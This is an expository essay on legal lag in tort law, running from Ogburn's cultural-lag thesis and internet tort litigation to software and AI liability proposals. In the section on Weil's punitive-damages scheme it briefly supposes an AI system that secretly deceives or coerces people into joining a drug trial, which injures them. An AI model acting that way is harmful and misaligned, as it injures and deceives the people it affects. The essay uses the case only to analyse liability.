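# Legal lag in tort law and the case for proactive AI liability rules

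## What is legal lag, and where does the idea come from?

Legal lag is the delay between the arrival of a new technology and the law's adjustment to it. Until the law adjusts, people injured by the technology may have no remedy, because the existing rules developed around older machines and kinds of harm. Lawyers have complained of legal lag with railroads, in vitro fertilization, computers and the internet. The idea comes from the American sociologist William Ogburn, who in 1922 used the name "cultural lag" for a wider pattern in which one part of a culture changes and another part that depends on it changes later. The law professors Michael Rustad and Thomas Koenig later tested the idea on internet lawsuits.

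Legal lag bears on whether a legislature should act early or wait when a technology may cause harm. It can enact a proactive liability rule, which sets out who pays for the technology's harms and takes effect before courts have settled the question through cases. Or it can let courts extend the existing rules as disputes reach them. If the law reliably arrives late, and injured people go unpaid in the meantime, that is a reason to act early, though it is surprisingly hard to say what "late" means.

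### What tort law does

A tort is a civil wrong, other than a breach of contract, for which the injured person can sue, usually for money. In England and the United States, most tort law is common law, which judges made by deciding individual cases. Each decision binds or guides later courts. When a case involves a new machine, the judge looks for the most similar earlier case. She may extend the old rule to the new facts, explain why the facts differ too much for it to apply, make an exception or, less often, overrule the earlier decision. Legislatures can override these judge-made rules by statute.

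Most tort claims rest on negligence, which is liability for harm caused by failing to take the reasonable care owed to the injured person. If a man lets a vicious bull run loose and it gores a neighbour, the neighbour can recover damages by showing that the owner was careless. Under strict liability, the neighbour would still have to prove that the bull injured him, but not that the owner was careless, and the owner's precautions would be no defence. Products liability covers harm from defective products and applies to their makers and sellers. Whether it requires proof of carelessness depends on the place and the defect.

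Some delay is built into tort law because courts develop it case by case. No court can rule until someone has suffered harm, found a lawyer, sued, and refused to settle. Even then, the court decides only one dispute, and it may take several more before anyone knows which situations the new rule covers.

### Ogburn's hypothesis

Ogburn's argument in *Social Change* (1922) begins with material culture, meaning physical things such as houses, factories, machines and raw materials. People use these things through customs, beliefs, laws and governments, and he called the parts of these that adjust to material conditions "adaptive culture". Rules for handling a technical appliance belong entirely to adaptive culture, while the family belongs only partly, since affection between relatives does not depend much on machinery.

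When material conditions change, the adaptive culture that suited the old conditions suits the new ones less well. It needs to change too, but does so only after a delay, sometimes of many years. This delay is the lag, and Ogburn described society during it as being in "maladjustment".

Ogburn wrote that adaptation could in principle come first, but that this would presume "a very high degree of planning, prediction and control". A proactive liability rule attempts this kind of advance adaptation. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a history of Ogburn's work on technology, reproduces the looser definition he had settled on by 1957. Under that definition, a lag occurs when one of two correlated parts of culture changes earlier or more than the other, leaving the two less well adjusted than they were. Technology need not be the part that changes first.

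Ogburn gave several reasons for the delay. Sometimes nobody has yet thought of the new arrangement. Sometimes legislatures have little time to act, as in his day, when most American state legislatures met only briefly every two years. He also pointed to divided interests, since one class may need a reform that society as a whole has to enact and another class may have to pay for.

### Fifty years of industrial accidents

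Ogburn worked through only one example in detail, and it comes from tort law. Before machine industry, he argued, most people farmed or made things by hand. Tools were simple, accidents were few, and the law of negligence handled them fairly well. Factories and railroads then caused many more injuries, but an employer sued by an injured worker could raise three defences. Assumption of risk meant that the worker had accepted the ordinary dangers of the job by taking it. Contributory negligence defeated the claim if the worker had been careless at all. The fellow-servant rule meant that the employer owed nothing if a co-worker's negligence had caused the accident.

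Workers' compensation eventually addressed the problem. It is a statutory scheme that pays injured employees according to the injury, almost automatically and without a lawsuit over fault. Germany had one in 1884. In the United States, the first lasting state laws came into force after 1910. Five states had them by the start of 1912 and forty-two by 1921, so Ogburn placed the adjustment at about 1915.

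He found the start of the lag harder to date, because nobody had counted early industrial accidents. He took the 3.5 million men whom the 1870 census recorded in industrial jobs and applied a death rate of about one per thousand, which he derived from figures for 1913. That gave 3,500 deaths in 1870, plus some 100,000 injuries that disabled a worker for four weeks or more. He thought that even if the true figures were half as high, the country already needed compensation laws. He dated the change in material conditions to between 1850 and 1870, which made the lag about half a century.

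He also had to show that the law worked badly in the interim, and his evidence for this is better. In 44 percent of the 902 accidents that New York's labor department investigated, the worker received nothing, not even medical expenses. Insurers in the state paid on roughly one reported injury in eight. When workers won, legal costs took 10 to 50 percent of the award. Legislatures had begun to limit employers' defences, starting with Alabama in 1885, but seven states never did.

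The starting date is uncertain because it rests on a death rate projected back more than forty years. "Lag" is also an odd word for this period, because the courts kept ruling in the employers' favour. The leading cases on the employers' defences date from 1837 in England and 1841 in the United States, when industry was already growing, so judges responded to the new conditions fairly promptly. Courts later caused part of the delay by striking down compensation laws in Maryland, Montana and New York as unconstitutional.

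Still, the case supports those who distrust case-by-case evolution, because a statute provided a workable remedy after decades of lawsuits had failed to. But the statute was hardly proactive, since legislators had half a century of accidents to learn from and foreign schemes to copy.

### What counts as a lag

To call any delay a lag, a person has to establish four things:

1. Two parts of a culture once fitted each other reasonably well.
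2. One of them changed.
3. The other changed later, or has still not changed.
4. Some standard tells us what "fitted" and "adjusted" mean.

Historians can use records to argue about the dates, but the standard for deciding whether the law lagged is a moral judgment. Ogburn held that it was unjust for workers to bear the whole cost of injuries that came from the nature of modern industry. Someone who believed that an employer should pay only when he is personally at fault could accept all of Ogburn's figures, and regret the accidents, without concluding that the law lagged in 1870.

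Ogburn knew some of this, and conceded that adaptation is a matter of degree and that changes are often too gradual to date. He warned that a proposal for reform does not prove a lag, since many proposals are bad. More awkwardly, he admitted that once somebody thinks of a better arrangement, the existing one will appear to lag. On that reading, a new idea about policy can start a lag without any new machine.

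Sociologists criticized the concept from the 1930s onward, and Godin reports that Ogburn had to defend it for the rest of his life. The bluntest criticism is Osborne's 2023 master's thesis, *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, which argues that nobody can measure the hypothesis, falsify it or replicate its results. In her view, it also presumes that the parts of a culture normally fit together and that progress runs in a particular direction. Briggle and Mitcham, in an encyclopedia entry titled *Cultural Lag*, accept that parts of a culture may change at different speeds and stop fitting smoothly. They argue that this doesn't make the slower part "behind" or mean it must catch up, because people might reasonably prefer to slow the faster one down.

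Alter (1988), in *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, argues that the idea lasted despite its subjective standard because it let social scientists criticise society while appearing to measure it. A writer could take a side on a disputed reform and present the position as a finding about timing. This should worry anyone who uses legal lag to argue for a statute, because "the law is ten years behind" sounds like a measurement but is often a way of saying that the law should be different.

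A defender can answer by stating the standard before measuring anything. The standard could be, for example, the share of injured people who receive payment, how long they wait, and how much their lawyers keep. Anyone can check those numbers, so a particular claim of lag could be shown to be false. Choosing the standard is still a moral judgement, but readers can see it and reject it. The judgement is also less arbitrary in tort law than it would be for, say, the family, because one purpose of tort law is to compensate people for wrongful injury. The economists Brinkman and Brinkman, in a sympathetic 1997 review, go further and argue that the concept can help people anticipate social problems and find policies to deal with them.

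Ogburn only partly followed this discipline. He collected payment rates, but added that compensation statutes would have been the better system even if lawsuits had reached a great many workers and paid them well, because litigation brings delay, expense and bad feeling. Those are fair reasons, but they mean that a good payment rate would not have changed his mind.

Critics have also disagreed about what the hypothesis implies for deliberate reform. In *An American Dilemma*, the Swedish economist Myrdal (1944) read Ogburn as a fatalist who thought deliberate efforts to change the world were futile. He quoted a 1935 passage in which Ogburn expected technology to keep its pace and "grave social disturbances" to continue. Godin's account suggests otherwise. Ogburn directed a 1933 government report that recommended speeding up the changes that lag and slowing those that come too quickly. With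 his colleague S. Colum Gilfillan, he estimated a median of thirty-three years between an invention's origin and its readiness for commerce, and in 1937 he argued that the interval before full use was long enough "to permit time for study and planning". His argument resembles the modern case for proactive rules, except that it depends on the interval staying long.

### From cultural lag to law

Some legal scholars think law can lag behind society even without new technology. Alan Watson, a historian of Roman law, argued in *Society and Legal Change* (1977) that rules of private law can stay out of step with the needs of a society, and even of its ruling elite, for very long periods. The legal sociologist Richard Abel reviewed the book in 1982 in *Law as Lag: Inertia as a Social Theory of Law*. If old rules survive through inertia, a bad rule about software may be bad for reasons that have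 little to do with software. Watson's thesis also shares a difficulty with Ogburn's, since someone still has to decide what a society needs.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, tries to do without the picture of a race altogether. The metaphor, she writes, treats law and technology as things that each stand at some measurable stage of progress. She asks instead what goes wrong when a technology lets people do something they could not do before, and sorts the answers into four types:

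1. A new activity may need a special law. Cars needed traffic rules to coordinate drivers.
2. It may be uncertain how an existing rule applies. If a faulty medical program injures a patient, the basis of liability may be strict liability or negligence, depending on whether a court classifies the software as a product or a service.
3. A rule may cover too much or too little. American courts admitted business records as evidence only in their original form or first permanent copy, but computer systems constantly overwrote the original. Many courts altered the rule to let printouts in.
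4. A rule may outlive its justification. From 1872 California law conclusively presumed that a husband who lived with his wife and was not impotent was the father of her child. Blood tests undercut the reason for that, and the state changed the rule in 1980.

Plenty of new technology causes none of these problems, because novelty alone does not leave a gap in the law. Bennett Moses retells Oliver Wendell Holmes's joke about a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a dispute over a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

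Her scheme also gives a more precise account of the employers' defences that Ogburn treated as a lag. In *Priestley v. Fowler*, an English case of 1837 about an injury involving an overloaded van, the judge reasoned that the servant was at least as well placed as his master to notice the overloading, and that making the master pay would encourage servants to be careless. An American court applied similar reasoning to railroads in 1842. Inventors then developed power brakes and automatic couplers, which only the railroad companies could install. The companies could now prevent accidents more easily than their workers could, but the law gave them little reason to do so. In 1890 just 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes. A federal act of 1893 required the equipment and removed the assumption-of-risk defence where it was missing.

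The standard here comes from the judges' own reason for the rule, which was to place the loss on whoever could best prevent the accident. This is a considerable improvement on Ogburn's approach because nobody has to decide what a well-adjusted society looks like. It still requires some judgement, because rules usually serve several goals and lawmakers who agree on the wording may disagree about the purpose.

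Bennett Moses's work does not easily support proactive rules, however. Suppose a statute requires every car to have anti-lock brakes. This unfairly excludes other systems that stop a car just as well, so the drafters rewrite it to require a certain stopping distance. But a car with poor brakes that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits would fail that test despite being safe. The drafters could instead require cars to "preserve human life", which no future invention will make obsolete, but that is too vague for an engineer to design a brake from. She concludes that careful wording cannot protect a statute against technologies its drafters did not foresee, and that agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to keep adjusting the rules.

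## What did Rustad and Koenig find about internet torts, and what caused the delay?

Rustad, a law professor at Suffolk University in Boston, and Koenig, a sociologist at Northeastern University, looked for legal lag by counting lawsuits. They called a tort committed on or through the internet a "cybertort", and recorded who had won such cases, against whom and on what grounds. Their first article, *Cybertorts and Legal Lag* (2003), covered 1992 to 2002. *Rebooting Cybertort Law* (2005) extended the count to July 2004 and restated the first article's main figures.

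By then American courts had given trademark owners and internet companies many victories but consumers almost none. Rustad and Koenig mainly blamed Section 230, a 1996 statute that bars courts from treating online services as the publisher of what others post. Their explanation is partly right, but a gap caused mainly by a statute is a poor example of slow courts.

### How they counted

The database covers internet-related cases in American state and federal courts in which the plaintiff won money or a court order such as an injunction. No public body collected these cases. *Punitive Damages in Cyberspace* (Rustad, 2004) describes searching for them in legal databases, jury-verdict reports, law firms' websites, company filings and newspapers. The database excludes cases that mention the internet only in passing. The word "internet" appeared in 1,559 opinions in 2002 alone, including one about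 a Forest Service rule that the agency had merely posted online.

Rustad and Koenig classified each victory by its main cause of action, or legal ground for the claim. They acknowledged that this was often difficult, because a company suing a spammer might plead an old property tort alongside state and federal computer-crime statutes.

In their 2003 article, Rustad and Koenig counted 114 cases with at least one tort claim. Forty involved business torts such as fraud or unfair competition, 32 involved interference with property, and 31 involved defamation, which is harm to reputation through a false statement. None were based on products liability, and very few were based on negligence.

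The 2005 update found 562 victories of all kinds. Intellectual property cases, including domain name disputes, accounted for 58 percent, and contract cases for 13 percent. Only 99, or 18 percent, were mainly tort cases. Federal courts decided 75 percent of the internet cases, whereas state courts handle most ordinary tort suits.

Rustad and Koenig then analysed 143 cybertort victories without explaining how these relate to the 99. The most likely explanation is that the 143 include 44 cases that were mainly about something else, such as a trademark, but also contained a tort claim. The 2003 article had counted cases that way. This explanation also fits a footnote in which they describe the breakdown below as covering cases whose predominant claim was in tort "or another substantive field".

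| Tort claim | Share of the 143 victories |
|---|---|
| Business tort or fraud | 35% |
| Defamation | 25% |
| Trespass or conversion (interfering with or taking property) | 24% |
| Invasion of privacy | 6% |
| Other intentional tort | 5% |
| Negligence or malpractice | 3% |
| Products liability or warranty | 1% |
| Emotional distress | 1% |

The one products-liability victory that Rustad and Koenig describe was narrow. A maker of electronic tags for people under house arrest had advertised on its website that its system would detect any tampering. A murderer cut off his tag while out of range of the home unit, so the unit detected nothing. The court rejected the claims about the tag's design and warranty, and the victim's estate won only because the statements on the website were false.

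### Who won

Corporations and other organisations won 58 percent of the 143 cases. Rustad and Koenig describe them as likely "repeat players", the legal scholar Marc Galanter's term for parties that go to court often and so have experience, money and specialist lawyers. Mattel and Playboy repeatedly sued over their trademarks, and America Online (AOL) over spam. But the 58 percent includes 18 victories by small companies and websites, which hardly fit that description. Individuals won the other 42 percent and were the largest single group. If the 143 do include 44 cases that were mainly about something else, and organisations won at least 34 of those, then individuals won most of the cases that were mainly about torts.

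Individuals rarely beat a company that had sold them something. In 28 of the 36 defamation cases, one individual had sued another. The nine winners in privacy cases had sued neighbours, employers or strangers. Rustad and Koenig found just one consumer who had won any remedy from a company over an internet transaction. That unusual suit accused eleven senior managers of Mortgage.com of fraud and breach of fiduciary duty, and settled for $4.7 million.

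In a 2004 article, Rustad found the same gap in punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. Among 484 victories from 1992 to 2002, he found 49 punitive awards. About half went to individuals, for wrongs such as stalking, workplace harassment and defamation, but none went to a consumer. Judges and juries were generally willing to punish online misconduct. When plaintiffs won money, they also won punitive damages in 26 percent of cases, compared with less than 10 percent for winning plaintiffs in earlier studies of ordinary civil litigation. Rustad suggests that the rate was high because every case involved intentional wrongdoing.

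Judges could also adapt old law quickly. When bulk emailers flooded AOL's system, courts applied trespass to chattels, a tort of feudal origin that covers interference with movable property. In one 2001 case, the court ordered the spammer to pay $2.50 per thousand messages, or $337,500 in all. So a general inability to adapt old torts to new technology was not what held consumers back.

In their 2001 book *In Defense of Tort Law*, Rustad and Koenig predicted that new torts would soon protect consumers online. They wrote in 2005 that they "were mistaken."

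### What a count of victories leaves out

This database includes only plaintiffs who won, whereas Ogburn's accident figures started from all injured workers in his data. It cannot show how many people were harmed online, how many of them sued, or how many lost or settled. It omits consumers who got a refund after one letter from a lawyer and those who never found a lawyer.

As evidence of harm, Rustad and Koenig cite more than 24,000 fraud complaints in the first half of 2004, with an average loss of $843. According to a footnote, the total is a projection by the National Consumers League, which stopped receiving most auction complaints after eBay removed a link to the League's fraud centre. Even an exact count would not show how many complaints involved a good tort claim against someone who could pay.

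A bigger problem is that Rustad left out small claims courts, because nobody reliably reports their decisions. A person who has lost a few hundred dollars would most naturally sue there, and in 2002 the median loss was $320 in online auction fraud and $176 when goods never arrived. Newspapers in Washington state had reported small claims courts ordering spammers to compensate consumers.

He also left out enforcement by government agencies. When the drug company Eli Lilly accidentally released the email addresses of 669 patients in 2001, it settled with eight states. That was a legal response, although no patient received damages.

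The treatment of settlements also looks uneven. The Mortgage.com settlement counts as a consumer victory, but a 2003 class-action settlement apparently does not, even though it required a software company to label its fake security warnings as advertisements.

Other errors make the law look more effective than it was. Many cases counted as victories were default judgments, which a court enters when the defendant fails to respond, and the winners often had little chance of collecting.

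The comparison with ordinary tort law is weaker than it first appears. Rustad and Koenig point out that 92 percent of tort cases in large American counties involved personal injury, while almost none of the internet cases did. But most of the county cases came from car accidents. Rustad and Koenig concede that the main reason for the difference may be that using the web does not usually cause physical injury.

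The data also don't show how long the adjustment should have taken. The first cybertort decision came in 1991, so courts had had thirteen years by the end of the study. That is short compared with Ogburn's half-century for industrial accidents, but it looks longer given that the internet reached 50 million users within four years of opening to the public, while radio took 38 years. The count is decent evidence that consumers seldom won substantial cases in court, but Rustad and Koenig give no benchmark for judging whether the law was late.

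### Section 230 and the athletes

Before 1996, American defamation law sorted businesses that carried other people's words into three groups. A publisher, such as a newspaper, was responsible for whatever it printed. A distributor, such as a bookshop, was liable only if it knew or had reason to know that the material was defamatory. A conduit, such as a telephone company, was generally not liable.

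Two trial courts tried to fit online services into this scheme and reached opposite results. In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the court treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not review what appeared on its bulletin boards. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), the court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened messages to keep its service suitable for families. A company could therefore increase its liability by trying to remove harmful material. Congress responded with Section 230, which forbids courts from treating an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of material provided by others.

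The statute did not mention distributors, so courts had to decide whether a service was still liable once it knew about a harmful post. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an impostor posted messages that accused Ken Zeran of selling T-shirts celebrating the Oklahoma City bombing. Zeran received death threats, and AOL was slow to take the messages down. The federal appeals court held that distributor liability was a kind of publisher liability, so Section 230 barred it as well. The judges feared that otherwise every complaint would expose a service to a lawsuit, and services would respond by restricting what people could post.

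Other courts extended the immunity to claims for negligence, invasion of privacy and emotional distress. In 1998 a judge dismissed AOL from a defamation suit over a gossip column, although AOL paid the writer $3,000 a month and could require changes to his work. The judge said he would have agreed with the plaintiffs if he had not been bound by existing law.

*Doe v. GTE* is Rustad and Koenig's most troubling example. Pornographers secretly filmed college athletes in showers and locker rooms and sold the tapes online. Forty-six young men won a judgment of $506 million, but the sellers had defaulted and disappeared, so the men had little prospect of collecting it. The athletes had also sued the companies that hosted the websites. In 2000 the trial court dismissed those claims under Section 230, before the athletes could use discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence, to learn whether the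 hosts had helped design the sites. The federal appeals court affirmed the dismissal in 2003, a decision that Rustad and Koenig also present as a ruling on immunity.

Even with the statute repealed, the athletes would still have had to show that a web host owes a duty to strangers whom its customers harm, and the common law is reluctant to impose such duties. Rustad and Koenig themselves cite the old rule that a champion swimmer with a boat and a rope may legally watch a stranger drown.

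The same difficulty arose in *Lunney v. Prodigy* (1999), a case Rustad cites. New York's highest court refused to hold Prodigy negligent for letting an impostor open an account and send vulgar and threatening messages. Rustad lists the case among the effects of Section 230, but the reasoning he reports concerns ordinary negligence. The court thought checking millions of subscribers would take too much time and money.

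The pattern of victories still partly supports Section 230 as a cause of the delay. The statute does not protect the person who wrote a defamatory post, and individuals did win against other individuals. It also exempts intellectual property claims, which flourished. But it covers only information that somebody else provided, so it did not protect a company from claims over its own defective software or its failure to deliver what it had sold, and consumers were not winning those cases either.

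### Contracts, missing defendants and small losses

Contracts better explain the missing claims against sellers and software makers. Rustad describes standard terms that disclaimed warranties, excluded damages and specified where disputes would be heard. AOL's customers had to sue in Virginia. Nokia sent disputes to a private arbitrator in Finland instead of a court. RealNetworks made consumers arbitrate but kept its own right to seek an injunction in court. American courts generally enforced such terms if customers had a chance to read them and signalled agreement, often with a click.

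Arbitration clauses discourage the people who sign them, and they also hinder the development of tort law, however quick and imaginative judges are. An arbitrator's ruling does not bind later courts, so a claim that goes to arbitration cannot help the law evolve case by case.

European consumers had stronger rights than American ones. By 2002, European Union rules let many of them sue a foreign seller in their home courts, and their statutory rights over defective goods could not be waived by contract. Both groups used the same internet, so the newness of the technology cannot explain why Americans had less protection.

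Victims often had nobody to sue because online fraudsters used false names and forged email headers, and many operated from abroad. Rustad borrows a comparison from the law professor Peter Swire, who likened large companies to elephants because they cannot hide from a court, and small operators to mice because they can vanish and reopen elsewhere. One man stole the domain name sex.com by forging a letter to the company that registered it. A court ordered him to pay $65 million, but he had moved money offshore and fled to Mexico. Better tort doctrine would not have helped find him. The immunity of web hosts mattered so much partly because they were often the only defendants who could be found and had any money.

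The advantages of repeat players widened the gap. AOL could use what it learned from one spam case in the next, while a consumer who had lost $176 could hardly pay a lawyer to serve papers on someone overseas. But small losses rarely justify a lawsuit offline either, so this part of the gap would probably exist without new technology.

### An early statute

Section 230 is a poor example of legal lag. Congress passed it only five years after the first cybertort decision, when two trial courts had disagreed and the Prodigy case had settled while an appeal was pending. The statute came close to being a proactive liability rule, except that it established who would not be liable. The courts also moved quickly, deciding *Zeran* the next year, and online services were the main beneficiaries of both the statute and the decision.

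Rustad and Koenig reply that Congress meant to remove only publisher liability and that an "activist judiciary" removed other liability too. A California appeals court took their side in 2004, but the state's supreme court had agreed to review the decision. If they are right, judges share the blame with Congress, but for going too far rather than acting too late.

Rustad and Koenig also accept that complete immunity made sense while the industry was young and lawsuits might have swamped it, but they object that the immunity remained in 2005, when the industry had matured. This is closer to Bennett Moses's problem of a rule that outlives its justification than to Ogburn's picture of a society that has not yet thought of a new arrangement. The remedy also differs, because a new statute can create a claim that courts have been slow to recognise, but here a statute was blocking claims. Congress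 could have narrowed it and let the courts resume the work they had begun in *Cubby*.

Besides Section 230, the federal CAN-SPAM Act stood in the way. According to Rustad, it gave consumers no right to sue spammers and overrode state laws that did. The Act took effect in January 2004, too late to explain punitive-damages figures that end in 2002, but it removed one way the gap might have narrowed.

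An early rule can also be hard to remove. Michael Rustad's publications page at Suffolk University lists an article with Koenig as forthcoming in 2022, when Section 230 was 26 years old. The article is on the case for requiring online services to take down harmful material after notice.

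## How is legal lag used to argue for new liability rules for software and AI?

Since 2005, Rustad and Koenig had wanted a takedown duty that would require an online service to remove or block continuing wrongdoing once it had actual notice. One of them had answered a Yahoo advertisement for a used Porsche at less than half its usual price. Shortly before the viewing, the seller wrote that he had left for France, where his wife needed a heart operation, and asked for a 10 percent deposit. Rustad and Koenig point out that if a victim had reported him, Yahoo would have had no duty to take him offline or even to warn other buyers. They wanted the service to bear the duty because it was usually in the best position to limit the harm. An American copyright statute of 1998 and a European directive of 2000 already used takedown rules that they could copy.

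Their next proposal concerned stolen data. In 2007 the retailer TJX disclosed that an intruder had compromised 45.6 million card numbers. American statutes required companies to tell customers about such breaches but gave the customers no right to sue over poor security. In *Extending Learned Hand's Negligence Formula to Information Security Breaches* (2007), Rustad and Koenig asked courts to recognise a duty to take reasonable care of personal data and to strike down contract terms that disclaim it. They argued that a bank's customer, unlike a skydiver who chooses to accept a risk, has no control over where her data goes.

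*Rebooting Cybertorts For The Internet of Things*, an article in the Harvard Law Record, discusses driverless cars and other connected devices. It is undated, but it places Ralph Nader's 1965 book on unsafe cars fifty-one years earlier, which suggests it was written in about 2016. The article calls on Congress to step in but does not say what rule it should pass. It argues that tort law should "resume its long-standing role" as a flexible set of remedies, and spends most of its length on the obstacles. These include Section 230, software licences, and a 2013 Supreme Court ruling that a company could enforce a ban on class arbitration even if an individual claim would cost more than it could recover.

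Apart from the takedown procedure, these requests are mostly to remove obstacles. Judges would keep deciding, case by case, what counts as a defective car or careless security. That is quite different from a proactive liability rule, so Rustad and Koenig are not straightforward supporters of one.

### Why insecure software has escaped liability

Even without Section 230, people who lose money because of faulty software would face the economic loss rule, which usually bars negligence claims for purely financial harm. American courts have heard claims over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that stalled a truck in an intersection, but faulty software more often deletes files, exposes data or shuts down a business. Musser (2025) reports in *Software Torts and Software Contracts* that developers face essentially no tort liability for such losses.

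Courts give two reasons for the rule. A moment's carelessness could cause strangers unlimited financial losses, and liability for them could bankrupt even a wealthy company. When the parties are a buyer and a seller, courts prefer to let them bargain over who bears the loss. Disclaimers in software companies' standard contracts usually remove whatever liability remains.

The pattern goes back to at least 1979, when a federal court rejected a proposed new tort of "computer malpractice" in a case cited by Scott (2008) in *Tort Liability for Vendors of Insecure Software*. Scott also points to an odd result of a 2002 statute on corporate fraud, which required executives to certify that their companies' computer systems were secure but required no certification from the vendors who supplied the software.

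As with the employers' defences, "lag" describes this poorly, since judges have had decades to consider software and have mostly chosen to keep the economic loss rule. The worry about unlimited liability is, if anything, stronger when one update reaches millions of computers. But judges have not all agreed. In a 2014 case over a data breach at the retailer Target, a federal court examined the rule in eleven states and found that six versions did not plainly bar the customers' claims.

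The rule matters less when software controls physical things. In *The Internet of Torts*, Crootof describes companies that can remotely disable a car, an alarm or an implanted medical device, which could obviously injure someone. She argues that contract and tort law together still shield these companies from liability.

American reformers have mainly proposed liability for security flaws. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to plan the country's cyber defences, recommended making companies pay when attackers exploit known flaws that the companies have not fixed. The Biden administration called for software liability legislation in 2023. Musser thinks that this focus on security is a mistake, and compares two failures that each spread through a software update and cost about $10 billion:

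- In 2017 Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from a Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. Linkos almost certainly could not have stopped them.
- In 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update, apparently without proper testing, and disabled computers in businesses around the world.

Nearly all the current proposals would expose Linkos to a lawsuit but not CrowdStrike, because no hacker exploited CrowdStrike's mistake.

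Musser adds that the line between a security flaw and an ordinary bug is often unclear. If a few pieces of tape on a stop sign made a driverless car read it as a speed limit sign and crash, the failure would be easy to describe as a bug, but engineers could disagree about whether the tape counts as a hack. A rule limited to security would also encourage companies to rush out untested patches for minor vulnerabilities, since they would be liable for the vulnerabilities but not for damage caused by the patches.

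He would limit who can sue rather than which kinds of flaw create liability. Developers would owe a professional duty of care, similar to that of accountants and lawyers, to customers who have a contract or a near-contractual relationship with them. A hospital could then recover its losses from a bad update, but a patient who lost a day's wages because the hospital cancelled an appointment could not. This would keep developers' total liability manageable, but would leave people outside those relationships who suffer financial losses in roughly the same legal position as now.

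The CrowdStrike failure should worry anyone drafting a proactive rule. It was one of the costliest software failures ever, and the proposal the Commission had written four years earlier did not cover it, despite decades of experience with defective software.

### The argument for acting early on AI

The argument for early AI liability rules has four main premises, which different authors supply:

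1. Courts can act only after someone has suffered harm.
2. A lawsuit needs an injured person who can sue and a defendant who can pay.
3. Settlements and arbitration end disputes without creating precedents.
4. Some harms from AI could be too large for anyone to compensate afterwards.

If these are true, waiting for courts may leave early victims unpaid and give developers too little reason to be careful.

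Scherer's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) calls courts "inherently reactive", citing the constitutional rule that federal courts may decide only actual disputes, rather than Ogburn or the internet study. Driverless cars provide some support for this point about timing. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her, but its emergency braking was disabled while the computer was driving. About two years later, Rustad's *Marshall Shapo's Sociological Torts Jurisprudence* reported that no court had yet issued an opinion on products liability for defective software in autonomous vehicles.

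But Scherer also warns that agencies trying to prevent harm may still act too late. An American federal agency has to analyse a proposed rule, get White House approval and invite public comment. By the time the rule takes effect, the product may already have hurt people or become obsolete. Agencies may also struggle to hire experts in a new technology, because private companies will pay a premium for the few people who understand it.

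The premise about solvent defendants comes from Rustad and Koenig, who draw on their own study. The athletes in *Doe v. GTE* won a huge judgment against sellers who had vanished. A fraudster who uses an AI model may be just as hard to find, which would leave the developer as the only defendant worth suing. This is a good reason to consider who should be liable and whether they can pay, but it doesn't by itself show that the rule must come early. It does favour a statute in one respect, because a legislature can require a whole industry to carry insurance and a court deciding a single case cannot.

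They also make the argument about precedent, mainly in connection with arbitration, which keeps disputes from producing court rulings. Settlements do the same. Uber settled with Herzberg's husband and daughter within two weeks of her death, so their claims never produced a ruling on the software. But settlements usually pay the victim, so the law may be compensating people tolerably well even while lawyers complain that they have no precedents to cite.

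The premise about very large harms is the most specific to AI. Its main proponent, the law professor Gabriel Weil, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes where compensation would not be feasible. A bankrupt company cannot pay its victims, and a severe enough disaster might leave no working courts. A developer that expects to pay only for smaller accidents will therefore take too much risk.

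Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes charging for a catastrophe in advance, through punitive damages in cases that could easily have been much worse. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and secretly deceives or coerces people into taking part. The drug injures 100 of them, causing $100,000 in harm to each, so compensation comes to $10 million. The jury also finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each injured participant receives another $20 million in punitive damages.

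The punitive award is 200 times the compensation, and Weil acknowledges that courts have been reluctant to approve such large multiples. Courts also normally require malice or recklessness, which would be hard to prove. He thinks state courts can change these rules but that legislatures are more likely to do it.

A developer deciding whether to release the system expects to pay the full $2 billion only if a revealing accident and a successful lawsuit are certain to follow. If the chance of both is one in ten, the expected punitive damages are $200 million. Weil concedes that his scheme works poorly if developers expect few such accidents. A larger multiple might restore the incentive in theory, but it could also make the award too large to collect.

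Neither this essay nor Weil's earlier summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, mentions Ogburn or Rustad and Koenig. Rustad and Koenig's evidence about internet lawsuits does little to support Weil's argument, which doesn't depend on their study being right.

### What uncertainty does to a developer's incentives

The usual way to analyse these incentives comes from a 1947 case, *United States v. Carroll Towing*, about a barge that sank after its owner left it unattended. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that whether the owner had been careless depended on three things: the burden of a precaution (B), the probability of an accident without it (P) and the size of the resulting loss (L). Failing to take the precaution is negligent if

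B < P × L.

Rustad and Koenig used this formula in their 2007 proposal on data security. They admitted that the numbers it requires are rarely available. At the time, estimates of the cost of a data breach ran from $90 to $305 per lost record, and nobody had reliable figures for how often breaches occurred.

Suppose an AI developer can spend $2 million on a precaution that removes a 1 percent chance of causing $500 million in harm. The expected harm is 1 percent of $500 million, or $5 million. The precaution costs less than that, so it is worth taking, and a court applying Hand's formula would find the developer negligent for not taking it.

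Now suppose that the developer sees only a 20 percent chance of having to pay if the harm occurs. The victims might be unable to prove what went wrong, or the court might apply the economic loss rule or enforce a disclaimer. The precaution then saves the developer 20 percent of $5 million, or $1 million, but costs $2 million, so a developer that cares only about money skips it. The precaution pays for itself only if the chance of being held liable is at least 40 percent.

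A clear statute could raise that chance, but it would not help if the developer could not pay the full damages. Even if liability were certain, a company with only $100 million to lose would expect to save $1 million by taking the precaution, and would still skip it. Weil proposes compulsory liability insurance partly for this reason. The required coverage would grow with a system's dangerous capabilities, and a developer that could neither buy it nor self-insure could not release the system.

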